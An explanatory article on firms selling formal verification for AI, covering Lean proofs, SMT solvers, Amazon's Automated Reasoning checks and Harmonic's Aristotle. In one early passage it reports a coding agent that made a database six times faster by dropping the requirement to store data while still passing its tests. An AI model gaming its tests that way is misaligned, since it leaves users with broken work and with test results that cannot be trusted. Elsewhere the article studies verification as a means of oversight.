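# Companies selling formal verification and verified reasoning for AI

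## What do verification companies sell, and what does a proof show?

Formal verification can be used to prove, with mathematical logic, that a program, a chip, a mathematical argument or a chatbot's answer meets a precisely stated requirement. For most of its decades-long history, it was a specialist craft with few industrial users. A growing number of companies now sell it as a remedy for unreliable AI. Amazon has a service that checks chatbot answers against written rules. Startups such as Harmonic, Axiom and Math Inc. build AI systems whose mathematics a computer can check, and older vendors offer verification tools for software, chips and trading systems.

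All of them address the same problem, which is that AI produces text, code and proofs faster than people can check them. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by its models on October 6, 2026. By the company's account, the models had worked for an average of three hours on each. A human referee can easily take months to check one. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use the proof software Lean, a sign error has already forced the retraction of three of the papers, none of which came with Lean code. Programmers have the same problem. Eisele's *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java* (2026) describes coding agents that finish a large change while people are still reviewing the previous one. The mathematician Terence Tao made the companies'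 argument in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, saying that without validation, AI is too unreliable for any serious application.

### Testing some cases and proving all of them

One of Eisele's requirements comes from inventory software: stock must never become negative. Consider a function that takes the current stock and the size of an order, and subtracts the order only if there is enough to fill it. In Lean, which is a programming language as well as a tool for proofs, it takes two lines:

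```
def ship (stock order : Int) : Int :=
  if order ≤ stock then stock - order else stock
```

A programmer would try it on a few cases. With 10 items in stock, an order for 3 leaves 7, an order for 10 leaves 0, and an order for 50 leaves the stock at 10. If the AI writing the function had mistakenly written `order ≤ stock + 1`, all three tests would still pass, because the fault shows only when the order exceeds the stock by exactly one. An order for 11 would leave −1. Testing every possible input is impractical, because two 32-bit numbers form about 18 quintillion pairs, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need almost 600 years.

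A proof covers all the pairs with one argument. If the order is no larger than the stock, the difference is at least zero. If the order is larger, the stock doesn't change, and it was already at least zero. These are the only two cases. The same argument fails at the subtraction in the faulty version, because the difference can now be −1.

In Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it*, Clark Barrett, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the verification startup &Truth, says the difference between testing and verification is knowing when you are done. Testing tools find many problems but can't show that none remain. Barrett sells verification, but his point is sound, and it matters more with coding agents because they can pass tests in ways nobody wanted. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, mentions an agent that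 made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data, and still passed its tests. A proof would have caught this only if somebody had written down that a database must store data.

### Specifications, proof assistants and solvers

That written requirement is the specification, a precise statement of what a system must do. The prover checks the system against it. Lorica suggests that a specification for a payment system might be that money cannot disappear during a transfer.

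A proof assistant is software in which people or AI systems write statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step. Most of the mathematical startups use Lean, whose main library, Mathlib, holds more than 200,000 theorems. This is the inventory requirement as a Lean theorem:

```
theorem ship_nonneg (stock order : Int) (h : 0 ≤ stock) :
    0 ≤ ship stock order := by
  unfold ship; split <;> omega
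```

Everything before `:= by` is the specification, which is that for any whole numbers `stock` and `order`, if `stock` is at least zero (the assumption `h`), then what remains after shipping is also at least zero. The last line is the proof. It makes Lean expand the definition of `ship`, split the problem into the two cases above, and pass each to `omega`, an automatic procedure for arithmetic.

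Users don't have to trust `omega`, because it outputs a full proof in a minimal logical language, which a small program inside Lean, called the kernel, then checks. Lean treats a statement as a type, as "whole number" is a type, and a proof as an object of that type. The kernel computes the proof's type and compares it with the stated theorem. If the two match under the rules of the logic, the kernel accepts the proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing kernels, identifies this comparison as the step that determines whether a proof is correct. An error in `omega`, or in the AI that wrote the last line, should therefore at worst cause the kernel to reject the proof.

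An SMT solver needs no written proof. It is a program that decides whether logical constraints over numbers, true-or-false values and other data can all hold at once. To check the inventory function, an engineer gives it the definition of `ship`, the assumption that stock is at least zero, and the opposite of the requirement, that the remaining stock is below zero. If the solver finds that these cannot all hold, the requirement is true for every input. If they can, it returns numbers that satisfy them. Those numbers are a counterexample, a specific input or sequence of events that shows the claim is false. For the faulty version, it might return a stock of 0 and an order of 1. On harder problems, a solver can run out of time without an answer. Barrett co-created cvc5, one of the best-known solvers, and told Latent Space that Amazon's production systems call it billions of times a day.

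Model checking suits systems that change over time. It automatically searches a system's possible states for one that violates a stated property. In a warehouse, it would try sequences of orders, deliveries and cancellations, looking for one that would drive the stock below zero. If there are too many states to check, the search stops at a limit, and failing to find a violation doesn't rule out one beyond that limit. Some tools combine search with proof. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay from Lean's developers, describes one called Veil, which works on protocols for networks of computers. Veil gives a specific failing run if a property is false, and a proof that holds for any number of machines if it is true.

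All these tools take formal input, but customers write in English. Autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary language or informal mathematics into a formal language, lets AI companies offer verification to people who have never used Lean.

### From an intention to a result in use

Every verification product connects five things: a person's intention, a formal statement of that intention, a proof or search, a checker, and a result that somebody uses. Mathematics guarantees only the steps from the formal statement to the checker's verdict.

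| Link | In the inventory example | Mathematically guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | The shop should not sell goods it lacks | No |
| Formal statement | `ship` never returns a number below zero | No: a person has to judge whether it matches the intention |
| Proof or search | Two cases, each settled by arithmetic | Yes, if the checker that accepts it is sound |
| Checker | The Lean kernel | Partly: kernels have had bugs, though some now come with proofs of their own |
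| Result in use | A Java program in a warehouse | No, unless a further proof ties the running program to the one in the theorem |

The theorem about `ship` doesn't fully specify what the function should do. A function that threw away all the stock and always returned zero would satisfy it. `ship` itself accepts an order for −5 items, because −5 is less than any stock level, and adds five items to the stock. The proof still succeeds because the theorem has no clause about negative orders. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* states that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody intended.

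Some misstatements do little harm. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and a = b = c = 0 is a solution. Any attempt to prove it will fail, so someone will find the error. Errors are dangerous when they leave the statement provable. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches its maximum, meaning that some point has a value at least as high as every other. If "some" and "every" are swapped, the claim becomes that for every point there is some point at least as high, which is trivially true because each point is as high as itself. Lean accepts the statement and a proof of it, although it is no longer the original theorem.

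AI translators often make errors of this kind. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish and colleagues (2026) gave eight autoformalization systems reasoning steps, some deliberately corrupted, to see whether the errors survived translation. Systems trained specifically for the task often turned a wrong step into something provable, much more often than general-purpose models did. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) pick out one case, in which the input was the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the answer is 45). The system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became a valid theorem. They also cite an agent that got 89.5% of graduate-level statements to compile in Lean, though only 60.5% were faithful. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a firm that sells expertise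 in writing specifications, but the figures come from other people's research.

An expert can catch most such errors by reading the statement if it is short, but it may depend on long definitions. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib, according to Xena.

The proof can also differ from the one that the customer has read. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalization. The first is finding any Lean proof of a given statement, and the second is faithfully translating a whole text, including its arguments. An AI can succeed at the first by replacing a broken argument with a sound one without saying so. They found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of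 fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. They also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, though this worst-case result does not show how often translators fail in practice. A buyer who needs to know only that a theorem is true can ignore the mismatch, provided that the formal statement is right, but it matters to a buyer who wants to learn from the written argument or check a paper.

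The checker is the best-protected part of the process. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that it hardly matters if an AI hallucinates while writing proofs, because the checker rejects invalid ones and is almost impossible to fool. Seven months later the Lean team fixed a bug that let a malicious program trick the kernel, Lean's proof checker, into accepting a proof of any statement, as The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records. The strictest checking procedure available at the time did not stop it. An independently written kernel did not share the bug but had a different one, and Ramana Kumar, who had discovered the Lean bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both. An honest mistake is unlikely to trigger such a bug, but The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones.

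Lean's developers have responded by verifying the kernel, the program that checks proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes a new kernel, con-leche, that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The proof shows that everything the kernel accepts holds in a standard model of set theory, assuming that the set theory is consistent. The compiler used to build con-leche could still be faulty, so Lean also ships a translation of con-leche into another programming language, Rust. A bad proof would now have to get past several kernels.

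A proof that passes the checker may still not apply to the running program, which is another way the inventory example fails. Lean's whole numbers have no upper limit, while Java's standard ones end at 2,147,483,647 and then wrap round to negative values. If the Java version of `ship` receives an order for −2,147,483,648 items when the stock is zero, it returns a stock of −2,147,483,648. The theorem still holds for the Lean version, but not for the Java one. Tolmach and Klaus describe a benchmark in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database, and Claude largely reproduced the textbook version of the protocol that Etcd implements. Such descriptions from leading AI models scored near 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the real code. A mechanical translator, ideally one proved correct, narrows the gap between the formal model and the program.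 So does running both on the same random inputs and comparing the results.

The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof's conclusion to hold in practice: the kernel, the specification, the compiler, the hardware and the assumptions about the environment. It is easy to leave something out. *When AI Writes the World's Software* presents a Lean version of the compression library zlib, with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports testing that program with random inputs and finding a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code on which every compiled Lean program depends.

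### From expert craft to AI-written proofs

For decades, the proof was the expensive part of verification, and only a few critical systems justified it. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts Georges Gonthier's 2005 formal proof of the four-colour theorem at about 60,000 lines. CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, dates from the same period, and the seL4 operating system kernel took years of expert work. Kleppmann guessed that a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs, and observed that for most systems bugs cost less than proofs would have, especially since users bear the cost of the bugs. AI changed this within about a year. In 2026 Claude produced the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose platform coordinated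 the work. Anthropic reports that earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. In October, Anthropic and the startup Theorem announced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

### What each company verifies

Verification companies can be grouped by what they verify, since companies that use the same tool may sell quite different things. Amazon's service translates a company's written policy into logic and checks whether a chatbot's answer is consistent with it. *Return of the Theorem* (Meijer, 2026) proposes checking actions in the same way, so that an AI agent could not send an email or make a purchase until a solver had shown that the step was permissible. For services of this kind, the specification is the customer's policy, which is rarely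 precise.

Harmonic, Axiom, Math Inc. and Logical Intelligence became known for mathematical proofs. Verification is easiest in mathematics, because mathematical statements are already close to formal and theorems don't depend on hardware.

Software is the most crowded field. Theorem, &Truth and older firms such as Runtime Verification and Galois work on it, as does Imandra, which analyses both program code and trading systems. The mathematical startups are entering the field too. According to Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, Harmonic's system Aristotle proved that a faster version of a C library for very large numbers was equivalent to the original. SF-Tensor, another startup on Fonseca's list, is writing a formal definition of the low-level language of Nvidia's graphics processors so that it can prove programs for them correct.

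Chips are an older market for verification. Chipmakers pay for it because they can't patch a circuit after manufacture the way a developer patches an app. Harmonic now offers hardware verification as well. Some companies also try to verify neural networks themselves, and hope to sell to makers of aircraft and cars.

### Verifying an output and verifying a model

"Verified AI" can refer to a check on what an AI system has produced or to a proof about the system itself, and most of this market offers the former. Checking an output requires no trust in whoever produced it, because a sound kernel applies the same rules to every proof, even one from a model that is careless or trained to deceive. This is an advantage for safety, but each check covers only one output. A thousand accepted proofs do not guarantee that the model's next proof will be valid, and they have no bearing on its medical advice.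 The proofs about 123 libraries are evidence about those libraries and prove nothing about Claude itself.

A proof about the model would treat the neural network as a mathematical function and show how it behaves over a whole range of inputs. For an image classifier, it might show that the label stays the same if every pixel in a given photograph changes by less than some small amount. Engineers can write such a requirement for a network that does a narrow task in a car or an aircraft. For a general chatbot, even stating the requirement formally is difficult, because nobody has a mathematical definition of "honest" or "harmless" that a prover could use.

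A proof can also cover an AI system's surroundings. Fonseca notes that Theorem has proved isolation properties of a sandbox, which limits what an AI agent can reach on a computer. As long as the assumptions about the hardware and everything else hold, such a proof holds whatever the agent does, so it gives no information about what the agent will try.

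## How does Amazon check a chatbot's answer against written rules?

Amazon sells this service as Automated Reasoning checks. It is part of Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters that customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, can apply to a chatbot. A customer uploads a policy, such as its rules on parental leave or refunds, and the service tests the chatbot's answers against it.

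When AWS previewed the product in December 2024, it was already using automated reasoning in its own storage, networking, virtualization, identity and cryptography systems, according to its *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks*. Unlike cryptographic code, which is already in a formal language, a leave policy and a chatbot's answers about it are in English. Language models therefore have to translate both into a formal language before a solver can check the answers against the policy, and no proof guarantees that the translations are correct.

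### From a policy document to logical rules

The service translates the policy once, in advance. According to *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, it first splits the document into passages. A language model picks out the statements in each passage that amount to rules and writes them in SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. If the model writes malformed code, it gets the error back and tries again. The service then combines the results, merging variables that seem to mean the same thing and dropping duplicate rules. From one 274-page document, it produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

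Suppose a policy says that a worker is eligible for leave exactly when they are full-time and have at least 12 months' service. This takes three variables and one rule, called R below:

```
(= eligible (and isFullTime (>= tenureMonths 12)))
```

Each variable also has an English description, which language models later use to match the variable to what people write. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls these descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy. If the description of `tenureMonths` is only "How long the employee has worked", the check is likely to fail when somebody writes "2 years", because the model has no instruction to convert that to 24 months.

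The customer is supposed to test the rules before using them. A report links each rule to the sentences it came from, and scores how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they reflect it. For people who don't read logic, fixed templates turn the rules into stilted English, so that no language model can distort them. A solver generates situations that the rules allow, such as a part-time worker with three years' service who is not eligible, and the customer marks whether each could really occur.

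Those scenarios test the rules. To test how answers are translated, the customer enters a sample question and answer and the expected verdict. Since November 2025, the service has also been able to generate these samples itself, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025). A correct verdict doesn't prove that the translation was right, though. If the model misread 14 months as 40, the verdict on leave would still be correct. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents, cites work by Singh and colleagues on detecting such mistranslations.

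Sometimes the source document is unclear. An and colleagues formalized Ryanair's refund policy, under which passengers may be entitled to a refund if their departure is delayed by at least five hours. It is unclear whether this includes passengers who took the delayed flight anyway. The policy also begins by refusing refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and lists exceptions only later. The automatic translation kept the refusal as an absolute rule, which contradicted another rule granting refunds to passengers who were denied boarding. The service detected the contradiction, but somebody who knows what the airline intends has to resolve it.

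### How the solver reaches a verdict

Suppose a worker writes, "I'm full-time and I've been here for 14 months. Can I take leave?", and the chatbot says yes. Several language models (three in An and colleagues' tests) separately translate the exchange into premises P (full-time, 14 months) and a claim C (eligible). A solver then checks whether the translations agree in meaning, even if they are written differently. In the researchers' default setting, all three must agree. A customer can lower this threshold to get more verdicts, but with a higher risk of wrong ones.

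The solver then checks whether R, P and the opposite of C can all be true together. If they can't, the claim is valid. It also checks whether R, P and C can all be true together. If they can't, the claim is invalid. If both combinations are possible, the claim depends on unstated information, and the verdict is "satisfiable".

| Full-time worker's service | Can R, P and not-C hold together? | Can R, P and C hold together? | Verdict on "yes, you are eligible" |
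|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | No | Yes | Valid |
| 10 months | Yes | No | Invalid |
| Not stated | Yes, for example at 10 months | Yes, for example at 14 months | Satisfiable |

The second row depends on the word "exactly" in the policy. AWS advises customers to write most rules in the form "if this, then that", and its sample rule makes full-time workers with more than 12 months' service eligible for leave. That rule doesn't exclude anyone else, so a chatbot's promise of leave to a worker with 10 months' service would be marked "satisfiable". It would be marked "invalid" only if the company also had a rule for who is *not* eligible.

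A solver is most useful when rules interact. An and colleagues made up an example of a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and there is a 10% tax. Visitors can buy credits at 60 cents for each dollar of admission, but using them caps the discount at 25%. A senior with $35.40 asks about a low-season visit, and the chatbot replies that the money isn't enough. The reply looks right because the visit costs $35.75 without credits, and two Claude models from 2025 approved it. The solver found that buying $15 of credits for $9 brings the total down to about $35.34. The models had ruled out credits because of the lower discount.

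But a solver can't detect a plausible mistake in R. Suppose the document said "more than 12 months", and the language model wrote "at least 12". A worker with exactly 12 months asks about leave, the chatbot says yes, and the solver returns "valid". The proof follows correctly from R, but the worker doesn't qualify under the company's actual policy. Having three models translate the answer doesn't help, because the solver checks all three translations against the same faulty rule. The two versions differ only for full-time workers with exactly 12 months' service, so a customer who never tests that case won't find the error.

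### What an application does with each verdict

The current documentation lists seven verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | What AWS recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows from the premises and the rules | Send the answer and keep the proof for audits |
| Invalid | The claim contradicts the rules | Rewrite the answer, or block it |
| Satisfiable | The claim is true in some circumstances and false in others | Add the missing conditions, or ask the user about them |
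| Impossible | The premises contradict each other or the policy, or the policy contradicts itself | Ask the user to clarify, then check the policy |
| Translation ambiguous | The language models disagreed about the meaning | Ask the user to clarify, or improve the variables' descriptions |
| Too complex | The text or the logic exceeds the processing limits | Shorten the text, simplify the policy, or say that the answer is unverified |
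| No translations | Some or all of the text doesn't fit the policy's variables | Add variables if the text is relevant; otherwise send it unchecked or use another filter |

The service checks for contradictory premises before it considers the claim, and returns "Impossible" if it finds any. Without this check, it could approve a false answer when, for example, a worker claimed to be both full-time and part-time, because a solver can prove any answer from contradictory premises.

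Amazon's check never blocks an answer itself but leaves that to the customer's software. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* recommends that the software send a failed answer back to the chatbot with the rules it broke, then check the new version. If the answer still fails after two to five attempts, the software should show a warning or a standard message.

Two of the three ways of calling the service require the developer to tag the text that needs checking. If the tags are missing, the request still succeeds without an error, but the service doesn't check the text. The only sign is a counter in the response that reads zero.

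A "valid" verdict may cover only part of an answer. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the verdict may be "valid". The service will probably list the fake note as untranslated, and AWS tells customers to treat that as a warning. But AWS's sample code for combining several findings ranks "no translations" as the least severe result. An answer with one proved claim and one that the service couldn't translate is therefore rated valid overall, unless the developer also inspects the untranslated parts.

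### What "up to 99% accuracy" measures

AWS made Automated Reasoning checks generally available in August 2025 and announced it in *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) describes the figure as "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS still used nearly the same words in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). AWS does not name a test, dataset or formula in any of these announcements.

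The closest published measurement comes from An and colleagues, who report more than 99% "soundness", meaning the share of *all* decisions that are not wrong approvals. A sound checker accepts only what is true, so a soundness rate would normally be the share of approved answers that are correct. The researchers call that share precision.

For example, suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 800 of them correct, and the checker approves 404, of which 400 are correct. Then 99% of the approvals are right, but half of the correct answers go unconfirmed. Soundness as the researchers define it is even higher, at 99.6%, because only 4 of the 1,000 decisions are wrong approvals. The last column gives the researchers' actual results.

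| Measure | Invented example | Amazon's test |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals that were correct (precision) | 400 of 404 (99%) | 169 of 179 (94%) |
| Decisions that were not wrong approvals (Amazon's "soundness") | 996 of 1,000 (99.6%) | 1,679 of 1,689 (99.4%) |
| Correct answers that the checker approved (recall) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 169 of 1,131 (15%) |
| Answers that the checker classified correctly (accuracy) | 596 of 1,000 (60%) | 717 of 1,689 (42%) |

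Only the second row reaches 99% in Amazon's test, though a buyer who reads about 99% accuracy "at detecting correct responses" would probably expect the figure to describe the third or fourth. A checker that never approved anything would score 100% on the second row's measure. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstaining, so they report recall alongside it. They chose it because customers with thousands of conversations a day want to know how likely any one request is to end in a wrong approval. That is reasonable to want to know, but calling it "accuracy" is misleading.

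The measure also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. A third of the answers in the test were unacceptable, so a checker that approved everything would have scored 67%. If the chatbot were wrong one time in 20, the same checker would score 95%. The share of unacceptable answers that got through, which was 1.8%, is more informative. If that rate held in practice, the checker would approve about nine of every 500 wrong answers.

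The result may not hold, because of how the researchers made the test. They began with ConditionalQA, a set of questions about documents in which many answers are correct only under stated conditions. To get unacceptable answers, they mostly altered correct ones, for example by deleting a condition or changing a yes to a no. They acknowledge that real chatbots may make different mistakes. The test had 377 valid and 186 unacceptable answers. Each went through the checker three times, so the 10 wrong approvals could come from as few as four answers. The altered dataset isn't public, so outsiders can't repeat the test. On the other hand, nobody had manually corrected the policies, as a careful customer would.

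An and colleagues also asked language models directly whether each answer was correct. When three models had to agree, they wrongly approved 30 answers, against 10 for Amazon's service, but they also confirmed about twice as many correct ones. With a single translation, the service did no better than the models, wrongly approving 27 answers and confirming 28% of the correct ones. Requiring three translations to agree gave the service most of its advantage, but cut the share of correct answers it confirmed to 15%. All these figures come from 2025 models, and today's should be better at both translating and judging.

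Having people correct the rules seems to help a great deal. In the Ryanair study, the uncorrected policy scored 96.8% on Amazon's measure, below the advertised figure, and confirmed a quarter of the correct answers. After several hours of human correction, it approved no unacceptable answers and confirmed 45% of the correct ones. But the test had only 18 unacceptable answers, and about two-thirds of its cases had played some part in the corrections. A checker that let through one bad answer in ten on average would still catch all 18 about 15% of the time.

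Low recall does less harm if the chatbot can repair its answers. With human-corrected policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of valid answers from 9% to 46%. However, the same checker guided the rewrites and judged the results, and each rewrite gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. On ConditionalQA, the researchers had other judges assess the answers after up to ten rewrites. Measured against a panel of language models, the service's soundness was only 89.9%. That panel is very strict and rejects most correct answers, so many of the disagreements may be the panel's own mistakes. Even so, the 99% figure describes a single check and may not hold after repeated rewriting.

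### Customers, limits and changes since the preview

AWS aims the service at regulated businesses such as banks, insurers and hospitals. The consultancy PwC, a launch partner, worked with AWS on a system for utilities that checks AI-written plans for dealing with outages. *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance*, an AWS post, describes a customer that reviews engineering designs for installations. An expert used to spend about eight hours comparing each proposal with regional regulations and internal specifications. Now Claude extracts the figures from the proposal and the service checks them against the rules, though experts still make the decision. The task suits the technology well because engineering limits are already close to formal. These accounts come from AWS and its partners, and they don't include a rate of wrong approvals in use.

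Amazon's service handles only US English. It can't check an answer while the chatbot is still writing it, and a check took 5 to 15 seconds on average in An and colleagues' version. Exponents and irrational numbers can make the solver time out. Tables, cross-references and unstated assumptions are hard to formalize without human help. Because a policy has to consist of rules, the service is of little use for a chatbot that gives general advice. It doesn't detect off-topic answers or stop users from manipulating the chatbot with hidden instructions, but AWS sells other filters for both.

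AWS has published two different limits on document length. At launch, it announced support for documents of up to 122,880 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 100 pages. Its current documentation sets a limit of 50,000 characters, perhaps 8,000 words, and tells customers to split anything longer and merge the parts. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* recommends starting with a single section anyway, and calls formalizing a whole complex document at once the most common mistake.

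The preview was available on request in one AWS region, Oregon. It could label an answer valid even if the answer was true only under unstated assumptions, which it listed as suggestions. The current version labels such an answer "satisfiable", which makes it harder for an application to send it out by accident. The general release added saved tests, generated scenarios and the adjustable threshold for agreement between translations. It also extended the service to six regions in the United States and Europe, and Amazon added Sydney in June 2026. Customers can now also use Amazon's Kiro tool to ask questions about their policies and correct them in conversation.

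In December 2026 AWS extended the approach from chatbot answers to agents' actions with AWS Greenlight, now in preview, which turns a company's policies into fixed rules for what an AI agent may do. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that it also looks for gaps and conflicts in the rules, such as a combination of permissions that would allow an action nobody intended. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, justified the product by saying that an agent that errs on 0.1% of steps has only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*). A proposed action, such as a payment of a certain amount to a certain account, is already structured data, so it should need less translation than a chatbot's prose. But customers still write Greenlight's rules in plain language, so a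 translation error can still turn "more than" into "at least".

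## How does Harmonic's Aristotle produce machine-checked proofs?

Aristotle, the main product of the Californian startup Harmonic, uses a language model to do the reasoning. The model writes proofs in Lean, and Lean's kernel accepts or rejects them. In Amazon's service, by contrast, language models translate and a solver does the reasoning.

Vlad Tenev, who runs the trading app Robinhood, and Tudor Achim, who had co-founded a self-driving company, started Harmonic in 2023. Achim gives the company's thesis as "mathematics is reasoning" in *Mathematical Superintelligence*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with both founders. On this view, a system that can break a mathematical argument into steps that others can check should be able to do the same in physics or engineering. Harmonic says an early version of Aristotle solved 90% of MiniF2F, a standard set of competition problems. In July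 2025, the company launched a phone app advertised as "hallucination-free" and announced a gold-medal-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It explained the method in a technical report that October.

### Searching for a proof

*Aristotle* (Achim, Best and colleagues, 2025) describes three subsystems: a search for Lean proofs, an informal reasoning system that proposes lemmas (intermediate results), and a geometry solver.

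The search starts from Lean code in which the word `sorry` marks each missing proof, and Aristotle tries to replace every `sorry` with a proof. At any point, Lean can display the current state, which consists of the known facts and the remaining goal. A language model reads the state and the steps so far, and proposes several next steps. Lean runs each one and either rejects it or returns a new state.

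In the inventory theorem from the first section, the step `split` leaves two goals and is useful only if both have proofs. But the original goal needs only one step that works. Aristotle therefore picks the step that looks most promising, then works first on the hardest goal it leaves. If that goal is hopeless, the search hasn't wasted time on the easier one.

The same model estimates how promising each state is, and the search uses these estimates to divide its effort among them. DeepMind's AlphaZero chose chess and Go moves in a similar way. When two routes lead to the same state, Aristotle merges them so it doesn't repeat the work.

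Aristotle can also try to prove the negation of any goal. If it succeeds, the goal is false and the search can drop it. This makes the system useful for finding mistakes in statements. When Harmonic ran it on a few chapters of Terence Tao's Lean textbook on real analysis, it found four exercises that were false as written and gave counterexamples. It proved all the others it received.

### Following one problem through the system

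A long proof has too many steps for the search alone, so the informal reasoning system cuts it into lemmas. Problem 4 of the 2025 Olympiad, for example, concerns a sequence of positive integers in which each term is the sum of the previous term's three largest proper divisors (divisors smaller than the number itself). The term after 72 is 36 + 24 + 18 = 78. The next is 39 + 26 + 13, which is also 78, so the sequence stays at 78 forever. The term after 15 is 5 + 3 + 1 = 9, which has only two proper divisors, so the sequence stops. Contestants had to find every starting number from which the sequence never stops.

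For questions like this, a language model with simple programming tools first proposes an answer. The model then writes a proof in English, reorganizes it into a series of short lemmas, and translates each lemma's statement into Lean, correcting any errors Lean reports. The search tries to prove the lemmas and can use any it proves when it attempts the main theorem.

One true lemma might be that if a term is not divisible by 6, the next term is smaller. If the model had written 12 instead of 6, the lemma would be false, and the search could refute it by finding the counterexample 6. That number isn't divisible by 12, but its proper divisors are 3, 2 and 1, so the next term is 6 again.

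A true lemma can also fail if it is too large a step for the search to prove. When an attempt at the main theorem fails, Aristotle marks each lemma as proved or unproved and returns the list to the model. The model keeps the proved lemmas and adds new ones. It is instructed to consider both whether the whole strategy was wrong and whether the steps were too big. This cycle can repeat many times. A bad lemma wastes computing time but can't make the final proof wrong, because Lean checks everything the proof uses.

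In the real run on Problem 4, Aristotle made another kind of mistake in one of its English proofs. The proof argued that once the sequence falls, it becomes strictly decreasing, and that an infinite sequence of positive integers can do this only if it eventually becomes constant. But a strictly decreasing sequence is never constant, and the correct conclusion is that such a sequence can't be infinite, because it would run out of positive integers. Aristotle repaired the argument while turning it into Lean, and kept the main idea. As the first section explained, a silent repair like this is a problem for anyone who wants to check the original text. Here it did no harm, because nobody needed the flawed draft, and the comments in the finished Lean file follow the corrected argument.

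Finally, Aristotle writes the proof to a self-contained file and runs it through Lean again. This run checks for kernel errors and lists the axioms the proof depends on, which exposes any remaining `sorry`. Achim told The Cognitive Revolution that proofs rest on three standard axioms, the best known of which is the axiom of choice.

### How checked proofs train the model

Harmonic started with an existing large language model and trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on many problems and learns from its successes. Lean checks the proofs, so no person has to grade them. There were too many practice statements to translate into Lean by hand, so Harmonic built an autoformalization system to do it. Translation errors matter less in training than in a product, because the model can still learn from a valid proof of the wrong theorem as long as the theorem isn't trivial,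 and Harmonic filters out the trivial ones.

The model learns which proof states are promising by training on states that the search proved and on nearby ones that it disproved or couldn't settle after considerable effort. Harmonic also turns goals from the middle of a proof into separate theorems, so each success gives several training examples. If a practice problem came with a human proof, another model judges whether the Lean proof follows it, and Harmonic discards proofs that don't.

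When Aristotle fails on one of the hardest problems, Harmonic retrains the model on the record of its searches and has it try again. Before the Olympiad, the retrained model solved problems that the original could not solve with the same amount of search.

### Geometry outside Lean

Facts that are obvious in a drawing can be awkward to prove in Lean. In Problem 1 of the 2025 Olympiad, a human would typically use the fact that a line crosses at most two sides of a triangle. Aristotle found a more algebraic proof that doesn't use this fact. For purely geometric problems, Harmonic has a separate solver built around Yuclid, an open-source program.

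Yuclid starts from a numerical drawing and finds the geometric rules that could apply to it, for example because two triangles have the same shape. It then derives new facts from these rules and from equations between angles and lengths, until it reaches the desired conclusion or finds nothing more to derive. Given prepared drawings, it attempts a standard set of 30 Olympiad problems in about 0.4 seconds on one processor core and solves 17. The others typically need an extra point or line that isn't in the original figure. AlphaGeometry, the Google DeepMind system whose approach Harmonic followed, uses a language model to suggest these.

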